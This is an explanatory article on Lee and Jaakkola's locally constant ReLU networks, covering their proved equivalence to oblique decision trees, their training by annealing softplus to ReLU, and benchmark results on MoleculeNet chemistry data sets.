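# Lee and Jaakkola's locally constant networks and oblique decision trees

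## Oblique decision trees, ReLU networks and the problem the paper addresses

A locally constant network is a neural network that divides its input space into regions and gives the same output throughout each one. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, proved that such networks express the same functions as oblique decision trees, whose nodes each test a weighted sum of the input features. One can therefore train the network by gradient descent, the usual method for neural networks, and then write it out as a tree. Guang-He Lee and Tommi Jaakkola, both of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, posted the paper in September 2019 and presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2020. The conference's page still lists it under an earlier title, as Jaakkola and Lee's *Locally Constant Networks*.

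### Decision trees and oblique nodes

A decision tree sends an input through a series of yes-or-no tests. Suppose a lender knows each applicant's income and debt in thousands of dollars. A small tree might first test, at its root, whether income exceeds 50. Applicants who fail go to a leaf, an end point of the tree, which holds the answer "refuse". Those who pass go to another node, which tests whether debt is below 20 and sends them to a "lend" leaf if it is and a "refuse" leaf if it isn't. Everyone who reaches the same leaf gets the same answer, so the tree is a piecewise constant function, meaning that it divides the space of possible inputs into pieces and gives each piece a single value.

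Each of the two nodes in this example tests a single feature, which makes the tree axis-aligned. Its cuts run parallel to the axes and its pieces are rectangles. If the applicants who repay are those whose income exceeds twice their debt by at least 10, the true boundary is a slanted line. An axis-aligned tree can only approximate that line with a staircase of small steps, each of which requires another node. An oblique node represents the boundary with one test, income − 2 × debt ≥ 10.

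In 1994 Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg, in *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*, used the staircase to argue for oblique trees, and wrote the general test as

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_d x_d + a_(d+1) > 0,

where the x's are the d features and the a's are numbers that training has to find. With every feature's coefficient but one at zero, this is the familiar single-feature test again, so axis-aligned trees are a special case. The pieces of an oblique tree are polyhedra, shapes with flat sides at any angle. Such a tree often needs far fewer leaves, though Murthy and colleagues conceded that it may still hold more information in total, because each test is more complicated.

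### Why oblique trees are hard to train

Training a tree means choosing its tests so that each leaf collects examples of mostly one class. When each test uses a single feature, choosing the test at any one node is easy. The program sorts the n training examples by each of the d features in turn and tries a threshold between each neighbouring pair, which gives about n × d thresholds to score. With 100 examples and 10 features, that is about 1,000 thresholds.

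Sorting does not help with weighted sums, because different weights can put the examples in a different order. Murthy and colleagues counted up to 2^d × C(n, d) distinct oblique splits, where C(n, d) is the number of ways to pick d examples out of n. Any d examples fix a hyperplane (the flat surface that divides the space in two), and a slight tilt can move each of them to either side. For 100 examples and 10 features, the formula gives about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ splits. Lee and Jaakkola quote a tighter bound of about 1.9 × 10¹³ for the same case, which is still too many to enumerate in practice. Finding the hyperplane that misclassifies the fewest examples is also NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would prove that P equals NP.

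Exhaustive search has made little progress since. *CART-ELC* (Laack, 2025) searches only the hyperplanes that pass through r training examples and give weight to at most r features. Even so, a single split with r = 3 and 5,000 examples takes an estimated 3 × 10¹⁴ operations, and Laack found that setting r to three or more required too much computation on most of the data sets tried.

Neural networks have far more weights than one oblique node, and they are trained by gradient descent rather than enumeration. Gradient descent computes how the error would respond to a tiny change in each weight, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error. In a tree, a tiny change in a weight usually has no effect on the error. If the lender's test changes from income − 2 × debt to income − 2.0001 × debt, in all likelihood no applicant changes sides, so the derivative of the error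 is zero and gradient descent has no direction to follow. If the weight keeps changing, an applicant eventually crosses the line and the error jumps. Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali, in *Alternating Optimization of Decision Trees, with Application to Learning Sparse Oblique Trees*, identify these jumps as the reason oblique splits are so much harder to optimise than single-feature ones.

One workaround is a soft tree, which sends each input down both branches at every split, with probabilities that vary smoothly with the weights. This gives the tree gradients, but every input follows every path, so no single chain of tests leads to the answer. Rounding the probabilities after training produces a hard tree, but it differs from the tree that training optimised. According to *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026), this step can severely reduce accuracy.

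### The methods available in 2019

Most programs built trees greedily. CART, which Leo Breiman and colleagues published in 1984, picks the best single-feature test at the root, divides the data, and repeats the procedure in each half without revising earlier choices. They also proposed an oblique version that adjusts one coefficient at a time, and Murthy and colleagues' OC1 added random restarts and random jumps. These searches still tend to stop at mediocre splits that no small adjustment improves. Wickramarachchi, Robertson and colleagues (2015), in *HHCART*, avoided searching over weights. At each node, HHCART reflects the data so that the direction in which one class spreads most lines up with an axis, finds the best single-feature cut there, and reflects that cut back, which makes the cut oblique in the original features.

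Mixed-integer programming avoids greedy search by optimising the whole tree at once. In 2017, Dimitris Bertsimas and Jack Dunn formulated this as a single problem, with yes-or-no variables for the tree's structure and continuous ones for its weights. A standard solver can then guarantee the best tree of a given depth, but this takes a lot of computation. Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali note that the trees in that work had depths of only 2 to 4, and a binary tree of depth 4 has at most 16 leaves. *Generalized Optimal Classification Trees* (2026) reports substantial gains in scalability, but also that the size of the problem still depends heavily on the number of features, which is a difficulty for the molecules that Lee and Jaakkola wanted to classify, with 2,048 features each.

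Tree Alternating Optimization (TAO), the method of Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali, starts from an existing tree and retrains its nodes from the leaves up to the root. While retraining a node, TAO keeps the rest of the tree fixed. It ignores training examples that both of the node's branches would classify correctly, or both wrongly, because the node's test doesn't affect whether they are classified correctly. Only one branch classifies each remaining example correctly, so retraining the node is an ordinary two-class linear classification problem, which existing software solves well. Nodes at the same depth receive different examples, so TAO can retrain them in parallel.

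Lee and Jaakkola regarded TAO as the best method then available but objected that it applied only to classification. By March 2020, however, Zharmagambetov, Hada and colleagues had also used it for regression in *An Experimental Comparison of Old and New Decision Tree Algorithms*, and UC Merced now distributes code for both tasks.

In 2015 Mohammad Norouzi and colleagues also tried gradient descent on hard trees, replacing the tree's error with an upper bound that does have gradients. Lee and Jaakkola pointed out that the gradients for the oblique nodes disappear wherever the bound equals the true error. They wanted a smooth stand-in for the tree itself, and they found it in a common type of neural network.

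### ReLU networks and their linear regions

A neural network consists of neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result, usually written z, through an activation function. In a ReLU network this function is max(0, z), which keeps positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The neuron is "on" when z is at least zero and "off" otherwise.

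Lee and Jaakkola's smallest example is one neuron with two inputs and z = x₁ − x₂ + 1. The table shows this neuron's results for four pairs of input values. Its last column gives the derivatives, the rates at which the output changes as x₁ and x₂ increase.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | z | State | Output | Derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | on | 2 | (1, −1) |
| (5, 1) | 5 | on | 5 | (1, −1) |
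| (0, 3) | −2 | off | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (1, 6) | −4 | off | 0 | (0, 0) |

The first two inputs give different outputs but the same derivatives. The derivatives are (1, −1) everywhere on one side of the line x₁ − x₂ + 1 = 0 and (0, 0) on the other, so they determine the result of the test x₁ − x₂ + 1 ≥ 0, which is an oblique node. Assigning one answer to (1, −1) and another to (0, 0) gives an oblique tree with a single node and two leaves.

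The same thing happens in larger networks. The activation pattern of an input is the list of zeros and ones that records which neurons are off and on. When the pattern is fixed, each neuron that is on multiplies its z by one, and each neuron that is off multiplies it by zero. The output is then a weighted sum of weighted sums, which simplifies to one weighted sum of the original features plus a constant, however many layers there are. The network is therefore linear on the set of inputs that share the pattern, which is called a linear region.

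Inside a region, each neuron's on-or-off condition is a linear inequality in the input features. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) derived from this, in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, that every region is a convex polyhedron, like the regions of an oblique tree. Each neuron's output is also linear within a region, so the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each neuron's output with respect to each input feature, is constant there. Anything computed from the Jacobian alone is therefore constant across the region too, which is how Lee and Jaakkola obtain a locally constant network.

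A network can have a great many regions. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, give an upper limit of 2^N regions for N neurons, one for each possible pattern. Often, some patterns are geometrically impossible. For example, three neurons in a single layer with two input features define at most three lines in a plane. These lines divide the plane into at most seven regions, so at least one of the eight patterns cannot occur.

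### Where the idea came from

Links between trees and neural networks are much older than ReLU. Ishwar Sethi published a way to turn a decision tree into a network in 1990, and a year later Brent (1991) called the idea "by no means new". Those early networks used step functions and logic gates to imitate a tree's tests. Networks were hard to train at the time and trees were easy, so researchers trained a tree and copied it into a network. By 2019 networks had become more convenient to train, and it made sense to do the reverse, as Lee and Jaakkola did, by training a network and copying it into a tree. Yongxin Yang and colleagues had already designed a network that represents axis-aligned trees in 2018, but its number of parameters grows exponentially with the number of features, while that of a locally constant network grows linearly.

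According to Orfanos and Lelis (2023), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, Montúfar and colleagues and Zhang, Naitzat and Lim (2018), in *Tropical Geometry of Deep Neural Networks*, noticed that ReLU networks branch like trees before Lee and Jaakkola did. The credit is fair if taken loosely. Montúfar and colleagues counted regions to measure how much depth adds to a network's flexibility. Zhang and colleagues studied a similar question using tropical algebra, which replaces addition with taking the maximum and multiplication with ordinary addition, and they matched linear regions to the corners of certain polytopes. Both works contain geometry that a tree could be based on, but they aimed to understand networks, not to train trees.

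The paper builds directly on Lee and colleagues' earlier work on locally linear networks, presented at ICLR 2019. People often explain a network's prediction by its derivatives, which indicate how strongly each feature affects the output, but these derivatives can change abruptly between nearby inputs. Lee and colleagues therefore trained networks whose linear regions extend further around the data. Their method uses the distance from an input to the nearest border of its region. Each neuron gives a candidate distance, |z| divided by the length of its vector of derivatives, and the smallest candidate is the distance to the border. For the single neuron above, at the input (2, 1), it is 2/√2, or about 1.41. The training objective includes a term that favours larger distances, in a relaxed form that is easier to optimise.

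That work already required the derivatives of every neuron with respect to every input, and ways of computing them quickly. It used the derivatives to make an ordinary network more stable, but the network still made its predictions in the usual way. In the later paper, the prediction is a function of the derivatives. Orfanos and Lelis point to the same feature when they compare the method with their own, which translates a trained ReLU network directly into a tree. For predicting numbers, their tree has a linear formula at each leaf, where a locally constant network has a constant.

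Lee and Jaakkola added a way to train a tree through a network's derivatives. The error depends on the prediction, the prediction on the Jacobian, and the Jacobian on the network's weights, so adjusting those weights moves the tree's cuts before the tree has been written out explicitly. A network of only ten neurons can represent a tree with 1,023 decision nodes. The Jacobian still jumps at the border of each region, and gradient descent on it works only if the ReLU is smoothed during training.

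## Why locally constant networks and oblique trees express the same functions

An ordinary ReLU network cannot compute the same function as a tree unless the tree gives every input the same answer. Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* that ReLU networks compute exactly the continuous piecewise linear functions. A tree that gives different answers is not continuous, because its output jumps from one answer to another, such as from "refuse" to "lend" when an applicant crosses a cut.

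A ReLU network can approximate a jump with a steep ramp. With one feature, max(0, kx) − max(0, kx − 1) equals 0 for negative x, equals 1 once x reaches 1/k, and rises steadily in between. A narrower ramp needs a larger k, so a true jump would need an infinite weight. Kumar (2026), in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, proved a general version of this for axis-aligned trees and networks with one hidden layer. Even with infinitely many neurons, the network's weights would have to be infinitely large in total. But Kumar also showed that comparing a smooth score with a fixed threshold can pick out a box exactly, so the jump can come from the threshold instead of the network's continuous output. Lee and Jaakkola get their jumps from the network's derivatives, which change abruptly when neurons switch on or off.

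### A lookup table on the activation pattern

Lee and Jaakkola call a network locally constant if it computes its output from anything that stays fixed within each linear region. Their proofs use the simplest case, which they call the canonical architecture. It looks up the output for a ReLU network's activation pattern in a table, g. With M neurons, the table has 2^M entries, one for each pattern.

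Their two-neuron example keeps the neuron z₁ = x₁ − x₂ + 1 and adds a second one:

z₂ = −4x₁ + x₂ + 4a₁ + 4,

where a₁ = max(0, z₁) is the first neuron's output. The second neuron receives the original features as well as a₁, because in this design every neuron is connected to the features and to all the neurons in earlier layers. The 4 in front of a₁ is the weight of the link between the two neurons. The table is g(0, 0) = 0, g(0, 1) = 1, g(1, 0) = 1 and g(1, 1) = 0, so the answer is 1 when exactly one neuron is on.

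When neuron 1 is off, a₁ is zero and z₂ = −4x₁ + x₂ + 4. When it is on, a₁ equals x₁ − x₂ + 1, and substituting this gives

z₂ = −4x₁ + x₂ + 4(x₁ − x₂ + 1) + 4 = −3x₂ + 8.

The second neuron therefore applies one of two different tests, depending on the state of the first. This is how a tree of depth 2 works:

```
x₁ − x₂ + 1 ≥ 0 ?
├─ no:   −4x₁ + x₂ + 4 ≥ 0 ?
│        ├─ no:   0
│        └─ yes:  1
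└─ yes:  −3x₂ + 8 ≥ 0 ?
         ├─ no:   1
         └─ yes:  0
```

For the input (2, 1), z₁ = 2, so neuron 1 is on and a₁ = 2. Then z₂ = −8 + 1 + 8 + 4 = 5, so neuron 2 is on too, and the table gives g(1, 1) = 0. In the tree, this input takes the "yes" branch at the root. The next test gives −3 + 8 = 5, so the input takes the "yes" branch again and reaches a leaf that holds 0. For the input (0, 3), z₁ = −2 and neuron 1 is off, so z₂ = 3 + 4 = 7 and the table gives g(0, 1) = 1. In the tree, this input takes the root's "no" branch, where −4x₁ + x₂ + 4 is also 7, and reaches a leaf that holds 1.

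### From any network to a tree

Theorem 3 in the paper extends this construction to every canonical network. The first step is to give each neuron its own layer. A layer of three neurons becomes three layers of one, with the links between those three set to zero so that they still don't affect one another. The network computes the same function as before. One neuron per layer is therefore the most expressive arrangement for a fixed number of neurons, and Lee and Jaakkola use it from then on.

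Each of the network's M neurons then becomes one level of a tree of depth M, with the first neuron's test at the root. When an input reaches level i, the tests above it have fixed the states of neurons 1 to i − 1, so zᵢ is a weighted sum of the original features plus a constant. The weights are the derivatives of zᵢ. All inputs that reach the same node share these weights and this constant, so the node can use a single test, zᵢ ≥ 0. After M levels, the path determines the full activation pattern, and the leaf takes its value from g.

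Other researchers use the same one-neuron-per-level construction on ordinary ReLU networks. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) turns a network with hidden layers of two and three neurons and one output into a tree with six levels, and extends the method to convolutional and recurrent networks. The leaves of these trees hold linear formulas, as do those of Orfanos and Lelis. In Orfanos and Lelis's worked example, the input (0.5, −0.5) reaches a leaf with the formula 1.2x₁ − 0.12x₂ + 2.84, which gives 3.5. Nearby inputs in the same leaf give slightly different values. For a two-class problem, Orfanos and Lelis add one more test, on the sign of the output, and the leaves below it hold plain labels.

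Sun and Tsiourvas (2023), in *Learning Prescriptive ReLU Networks*, also obtain constant leaves by comparing outputs. Their network predicts the outcome of each of K treatments and picks the treatment with the lowest prediction. To convert the network to a tree, they replace its output layer with K(K − 1)/2 neurons, one for the difference between each pair of predictions, and then apply Lee and Jaakkola's result. With N hidden neurons, the tree has depth N + K(K − 1)/2, so ten treatments add 45 levels. This method works when the answer is a choice among a few options, but unlike the lookup table, it can't assign an arbitrary number to each leaf.

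### From any tree to a network

Theorem 2 gives the other direction. Its proof first balances the tree so that every path has the same length. The lender's tree from the earlier example has a leaf directly below its root, for applicants with too little income. Replacing that leaf with a dummy node, whose test 0 ≥ −1 always passes, leaves the tree's outputs unchanged.

A balanced tree of depth T has 2^T − 1 decision nodes. The proof builds a network with a single hidden layer of 2^T − 1 neurons and copies each node's weights and constant into its own neuron. Neurons in the same layer do not feed into one another, so any set of weights can be copied. The table g then determines which leaf an input reaches, using only the T neurons on that leaf's path.

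The tree drawn above has three nodes, so the network constructed in the proof has three neurons: x₁ − x₂ + 1, −4x₁ + x₂ + 4 and −3x₂ + 8. If the first neuron is off, the state of the second determines which leaf's value the table returns, and if the first is on, the state of the third does. Because the remaining neuron has no effect in either case, each of the four leaf values appears in two of the table's eight entries.

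The two theorems prove that locally constant networks of all sizes and oblique trees of all sizes express the same functions. But the conversions do not undo each other. The example began as a two-neuron network, which Theorem 3 turned into a tree of depth 2. Theorem 2 turns that tree into a three-neuron network, and applying Theorem 3 again gives a tree of depth 3. Converting a depth-12 tree with Theorem 2 would require 4,095 neurons and a table of 2^4095 entries, which is too large to build in practice.

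*Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees* (Panda, Genest and colleagues, 2024) turns a similar idea into a usable network. It also gives every node its own neuron, but it replaces the table with fixed weights. Each node's z passes through two ReLUs, max(0, z) and max(0, −z), so one value is positive and the other is zero. A leaf's score is the sum of these values over all nodes, except those that stand for an answer contradicting the leaf's path. The correct leaf has the highest score because its sum omits only zeros, while every other leaf's sum omits at least one positive value. For the input (2, 1), the three nodes of the example have z values of 2, −3 and 5. The correct leaf scores 2 + 3 + 5 = 10, and the others score 8, 5 and 5. The network's trainable weights match the tree's weights one for one, so it has as many of them as the tree and can represent any tree of the chosen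 shape.

### How the nodes share weights

Lee and Jaakkola's networks need far fewer, because the nodes at each level of the tree come from one neuron. In the two-neuron example, the second-level nodes have weights (−4, 1) and (0, −3). These differ by (4, −4), which is the root's weights, (1, −1), times the link weight, 4. Whatever weights the two neurons have, the second-level nodes' weights can differ only by a multiple of the root's.

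For a node at level i, the weights are

wᵢ = Wᵢ + Σₖ (link from neuron k to neuron i) × rₖ × wₖ,

where Wᵢ holds neuron i's own weights on the features, the sum runs over the earlier levels k, wₖ is the weight vector of the node that the path visits at level k, and rₖ is 1 if the answer there was yes and 0 if it was no. All nodes at level i have the same Wᵢ. They differ only in which earlier weight vectors they add.

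Lemma 6 follows from this formula. If the paths to two nodes at the same level differ in a single answer, the nodes' weights differ by a multiple of the weights at the node that gave the answer. The multiple need not be a single link weight. The paper's three-neuron example adds

z₃ = −x₁ + x₂ + 1.5a₁ − 0.3a₂ − 3.

The third-level node on the path (yes, yes) has weights (0.5, 0.4), and the one on the path (no, yes) has weights (0.2, 0.7). The difference is (0.3, −0.3), which is 0.3 times the root's weights. The direct link from neuron 1 contributes 1.5 to this factor, and the indirect route through neuron 2 contributes 4 × (−0.3) = −1.2, for a total of 0.3.

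Proposition 7 covers paths that differ in several answers. The difference in weights is then a sum of multiples, one for each node on the first path whose answer differs. The proof changes those answers one at a time, from the last to the first, and applies Lemma 6 at each step.

The constants in the tests follow the same rule. In the two-neuron example they are 4 and 8 at the second level and 1 at the root, and 8 − 4 = 4 × 1. One second-level test therefore equals the other plus 4z₁. On the root's line, z₁ is zero and the two tests coincide, so both second-level cuts meet that line at the same point, (5/3, 8/3). The second neuron's boundary bends there but stays connected. In an unrestricted oblique tree, the cuts on the two sides of the root could meet its line at different points.

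### What sharing saves and what it rules out

Lee and Jaakkola's largest single networks had 12 neurons. Each molecule has 2,048 features, so such a network has 12 × 2,048 = 24,576 weights on the features and 66 on the links between neurons, or about 24,600 in all. The equivalent tree has 4,095 decision nodes with 2,048 weights each, or 8,386,560 weights in all.

The network needs fewer parameters than an explicit tree for the decision nodes, but more for the leaves. Only the proofs use the table g. The classification experiments replaced it with a linear function that has about 24,600 weights for each output, while an explicit tree would need 4,096 leaf values. The saving in the decision nodes is large enough that the whole network is still about 170 times smaller than the tree.

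Sharing also helps with nodes that no training example reaches. A conventional tree has no data from which to learn the test at such a node. In a locally constant network, the neuron that supplies this test also supplies the tests at the other nodes on that level, so training on examples that reach those nodes adjusts its weights.

However, M neurons cannot produce every tree of depth M, as Lee and Jaakkola acknowledge. One example is a tree with three features that tests x₁ ≥ 0 at the root, x₂ ≥ 0 on one side and x₃ ≥ 0 on the other, and has four leaves with different values. A two-neuron network would need root weights in the direction (1, 0, 0) and second-level weights (0, p, 0) and (0, 0, q), with p and q not zero. The second-level weights would have to differ by a multiple of the root weights, but they differ by (0, p, −q), which is never a multiple of (1, 0, 0), so no network has these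 weights. Giving the first neuron another test does not help. The cut at x₁ = 0 is the only one that runs through the whole space, and if the first neuron did not make it, the second would have to make two different cuts on the same side of the first neuron's cut.

By Theorem 2, three neurons are enough, one each for x₁, x₂ and x₃. In general, depth-M trees can express every function that a network with M neurons can, and a network with 2^M − 1 neurons can express every depth-M tree. For M = 12, those neuron counts are 12 and 4,095. Lee and Jaakkola say that limiting the network to M neurons also guards against overfitting, because a few parameters determine many nodes.

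### Reading the derivatives instead of the pattern

The canonical architecture is easy to reason about, but gradient descent cannot train it, just as it cannot train a tree directly, because a tiny change in a weight almost never changes the activation pattern. Lee and Jaakkola's standard architecture replaces the pattern with the Jacobian, and the table with a function g that can be a neural network. If the weight −4 in the second neuron changes to −4.01, the Jacobian changes slightly, and so does the prediction.

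The table lists the derivatives of both neurons' outputs in the two-neuron example.

| Activation pattern | Derivatives of a₁ | Derivatives of a₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (−4, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (0, −3) | 0 |

Each pattern has its own Jacobian, so either one determines the other. Theorem 8 proves this in general, and also proves that the two architectures are equally expressive for any given set of neurons. The pattern clearly determines the Jacobian, and one can recover the pattern from the Jacobian by going through the neurons in order. A neuron that is off has derivatives of zero, and one that is on normally does not. If a neuron is on but all its derivatives are zero, its z does not depend on the input, given the states of the earlier neurons, so it can never be off.

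There are at most 2^M different Jacobians. A large enough neural network can assign any chosen values to a finite list of distinct inputs, so a suitable g can reproduce any table that maps Jacobians to outputs. In practice Lee and Jaakkola also gave g the constant term of each neuron's output, which the proof doesn't need.

The proof needs g to be flexible, and the linear g used in the classification experiments isn't flexible enough in general. It still produces an oblique tree, but it cannot give the leaves arbitrary scores. In any region, the formula for the weights gives the derivatives of neuron i's output as a combination of the feature weights W₁ to Wᵢ, so the region determines i coefficients for that neuron. Twelve neurons have 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78 coefficients. A linear g outputs a weighted sum of these coefficients plus a constant. Whatever the neurons' weights, the leaf scores therefore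 span at most 79 dimensions, although there can be up to 4,096 leaves. Including the constant terms does not raise this limit, because they are combinations with the same coefficients.

With two neurons the limit is four dimensions for four leaves, which is no restriction. Adding the x₁-derivative of a₁, −1/6 of the x₁-derivative of a₂ and 1/3 of its x₂-derivative reproduces the answers in the table exactly. With three neurons there are seven dimensions for eight leaves, and this already rules out the paper's own three-neuron example, in which Lee and Jaakkola set the answer to 1 when an odd number of neurons are on. If s stands for a leaf's score under a linear g, the weights of those three neurons force

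s(000) + s(101) + 5s(011) + 5s(110) = s(001) + s(100) + 5s(010) + 5s(111).

The leaves on the left should all give 0 and those on the right should all give 1. The two weighted sums are equal and the weights on each side add up to 12, so no linear g can score every leaf on the right above every leaf on the left. Training can find neuron weights that fit the data better, but with 12 neurons the limit of 79 dimensions remains. A g with hidden layers, which Lee and Jaakkola allowed in their regression experiment, can avoid this limit.

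## How the network is trained and how accurate it is

Using the Jacobian instead of the activation pattern lets gradient descent adjust a neuron's weights, but only on inputs that turn the neuron on. In the single-neuron example, z = x₁ − x₂ + 1, the input (0, 3) turns the neuron off. Its derivatives stay at (0, 0) after any small change to the weights, so gradient descent cannot use this input to adjust them. If a neuron is off for every training example, its weights never change.

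Neurons that are on have a subtler problem. Their state jumps from 0 to 1 at the cut and is flat on either side, so the gradient does not reflect the effect of moving the cut far enough to put an example on the other side. Gradient descent can still adjust the values that g receives from the two sides.

### Annealing from softplus to ReLU

Lee and Jaakkola dealt with both problems by starting from softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), a smooth curve that stays close to the ReLU when z is far from zero. Its slope rises gradually from 0 to 1, so every neuron is partly on for every input, and shifting a cut changes the slope at the inputs near it. During training they blend the two functions:

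a = λ × max(0, z) + (1 − λ) × log(1 + eᶻ),

where λ is the current epoch divided by the total number of epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). This gradual change is called annealing. The table shows its effect on two neurons, one off and one on.

| λ | Slope at z = −2 | Slope at z = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (softplus) | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| 0.5 | 0.060 | 0.940 |
| 0.9 | 0.012 | 0.988 |
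| 1 (ReLU) | 0 | 1 |

Halfway through training, the input (0, 3) therefore gives derivatives of about (0.06, −0.06) instead of (0, 0), and these change with the weights. For classification, Lee and Jaakkola trained for 30 epochs and divided the step size by ten every ten epochs, so the largest steps came while the neurons were still smooth. In the last epoch λ is 1, so the finished network is exactly locally constant and converts to a hard tree without rounding.

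A fixed annealing schedule requires training to have a known end. Orfanos (2023), in *Learning Programmatic Policies from ReLU Neural Networks*, objected that this makes the method unsuitable for incremental learning, where a model is updated as new experience arrives, because it isn't clear how to repeat the annealing for each update. The ordinary ReLU networks that Orfanos converts to trees don't need an annealing schedule.

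### Computing the derivatives in one pass

The network needs the derivatives of every neuron before it can make a prediction. Standard software computes the derivatives of one output at a time, by working backwards from it, and would repeat much of the same work for each neuron. Lee and Jaakkola work forwards instead. The first neuron's derivatives are its slope times its feature weights. Each later neuron i follows the formula for a node's weights, with slopes in place of the yes-or-no answers:

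derivatives of aᵢ = slopeᵢ × (Wᵢ + Σₖ link from neuron k to neuron i × derivatives of aₖ).

The derivatives of the earlier neurons are already in memory.

In the three-neuron example, the input (8, 1) turns every neuron on, so each slope is 1 once training is over. The first neuron's derivatives are (1, −1). The second neuron's derivatives are (−4, 1) + 4 × (1, −1) = (0, −3). The third neuron's derivatives are (−1, 1) + 1.5 × (1, −1) − 0.3 × (0, −3) = (0.5, 0.4), which are the tree's weights at the third-level node on this path.

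Lee and Jaakkola calculate that the work grows with the square of the number of neurons, compared with the cube for the backward method. A graphics processor can add up each sum in parallel, which reduces the growth to linear, as for an ordinary network. Training then differentiates these steps again to find how the error changes with each weight.

### DropConnect and two looser versions

Lee and Jaakkola also used DropConnect, which Li Wan and colleagues published in 2013. It sets random weights to zero at each training step, which makes the network less dependent on any one of them. The more common dropout removes whole neurons, which is too drastic in a network with at most 12.

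Because the tree's nodes share weights, dropping a single weight can alter many nodes. If DropConnect removes the link with weight 4 in the two-neuron example, both second-level nodes apply the same test, −4x₁ + x₂ + 4 ≥ 0. Dropping weights at random can also switch on a neuron that was off, which gives it a learning signal.

Two variants are not exact trees. An approximately locally constant network (ALCN) uses softplus throughout, with λ fixed at 0, so its output still varies a little within each region. An ensemble (ELCN) adds up the outputs of many networks. Lee and Jaakkola train these one after another, each to improve the total so far, and keep only the predictions of the earlier ones in memory. They introduced the ensemble because one network with M neurons has at most 2^M different outputs, which is restrictive for regression. In the experiments they built it from ALCNs, so the ELCN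 scores are not those of exact trees or sums of exact trees. Each ALCN had 12 neurons, and an ensemble had up to 64 of them for classification and up to 512 for regression.

### The original experiments

Lee and Jaakkola tested all three on five data sets from MoleculeNet, a collection of chemistry benchmarks. Four are classification tasks: Bace (1,513 molecules, labelled by whether they bind to an enzyme), HIV (41,127 molecules, labelled by whether they stop the virus replicating), SIDER (1,427 drugs and 27 kinds of side effect) and Tox21 (7,831 compounds and 12 tests of toxicity). Each molecule is represented by a list of 2,048 zeros and ones that records which chemical substructures it contains. The task in the fifth, PDBbind, is to predict how strongly a molecule binds to a protein, for 11,908 pairs.

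Lee and Jaakkola tried depths from 2 to 12 for each single-tree method, trained a separate model for each label, and averaged the results over ten random seeds. Classification is scored by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so higher is better and 0.5 is chance. PDBbind is scored by root-mean-square error (RMSE), so lower is better.

| Method | Bace | HIV | SIDER | Tox21 | PDBbind (RMSE) |
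|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CART | 0.652 | 0.544 | 0.570 | 0.651 | 1.573 |
| HHCART | 0.545 | 0.636 | 0.570 | 0.638 | 1.530 |
| TAO | 0.734 | 0.627 | 0.577 | 0.676 | – |
| LCN | 0.839 | 0.728 | 0.624 | 0.781 | 1.508 |
| ALCN | 0.854 | 0.738 | 0.653 | 0.814 | 1.369 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.859 | 0.748 | 0.668 | 0.812 | 1.247 |
| Random forest | 0.869 | 0.796 | 0.685 | 0.839 | 1.256 |
| ELCN | 0.874 | 0.757 | 0.685 | 0.822 | 1.219 |

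The locally constant network (LCN) beat the other single trees on every data set. Lee and Jaakkola wrote that it always did so "by a large margin", which is fair for Bace, HIV and Tox21, where it led by about 0.09 to 0.11. On SIDER it led TAO by 0.047, and LCN's standard deviation across seeds was 0.044. On PDBbind, where they could not apply TAO, LCN's error was only 1.4% below HHCART's.

ALCN was more accurate than LCN on all five data sets, most of all on PDBbind, so using an exact tree lowered accuracy. An ordinary ReLU network of the same design, with a linear formula in each region, also beat LCN on HIV, SIDER and Tox21, but not on the other two. Among the ensembles, ELCN beat gradient boosting, which adds up trees that correct one another's errors, on all five. Random forest, which averages independently trained trees, beat ELCN on HIV and Tox21 and tied with it on SIDER.

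Lee and Jaakkola used the HIV data set to check which parts of the training method mattered. The network failed to learn properly until they added annealing. Adding DropConnect as well improved both the fit to the training data and the results on new molecules. Of the rival methods, only TAO fitted the training data about as well as LCN, but it overfitted. Its accuracy on new molecules fell as the tree grew, while LCN's kept rising with depth. They published this comparison only for HIV, so it doesn't show how much annealing or DropConnect contributed to the results on the other four data sets.

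Lee and Jaakkola also looked at leaves that no training example reaches. On Bace, a 12-neuron network has 4,096 possible activation patterns, but the training molecules produced only 86 of them. The test molecules produced 40, of which 11 were new. A version of the AUC restricted to molecules with new patterns was 0.889, compared with 0.839 for the rest. With 11 neurons, the figures were 0.773 and 0.843. Under 8% of the small test set had new patterns, so these figures are noisy and show only that the network's predictions in such leaves were far better than chance.

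### The retest by Karthikeyan and colleagues

Four of Lee and Jaakkola's five tasks used molecules with 2,048 features, which are unusual data. Karthikeyan, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Accurate Decision Trees with Bandit Feedback via Quantized Gradient Descent*, ran the published code on 12 classification and 8 regression data sets, including HIV, Bace and PDBbind. They were comparing it with their own method, but they tuned Lee and Jaakkola's generously, trying two optimisers, ten step sizes, four dropout rates and up to five hidden layers in g, at depths from 2 to 10.

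Their own method, Dense Gradient Trees (DGT), gives every node its own weights, so it can represent any oblique tree of the chosen depth. It makes predictions with hard tests and uses a smoother function only to compute gradients. Each leaf gets +1 for every test on its path whose result leads toward that leaf, and −1 for every test whose result leads away from it. For the three-node tree from the earlier example and the input (2, 1), the leaf the input reaches scores 2 and the others score 0, 0 and −2.

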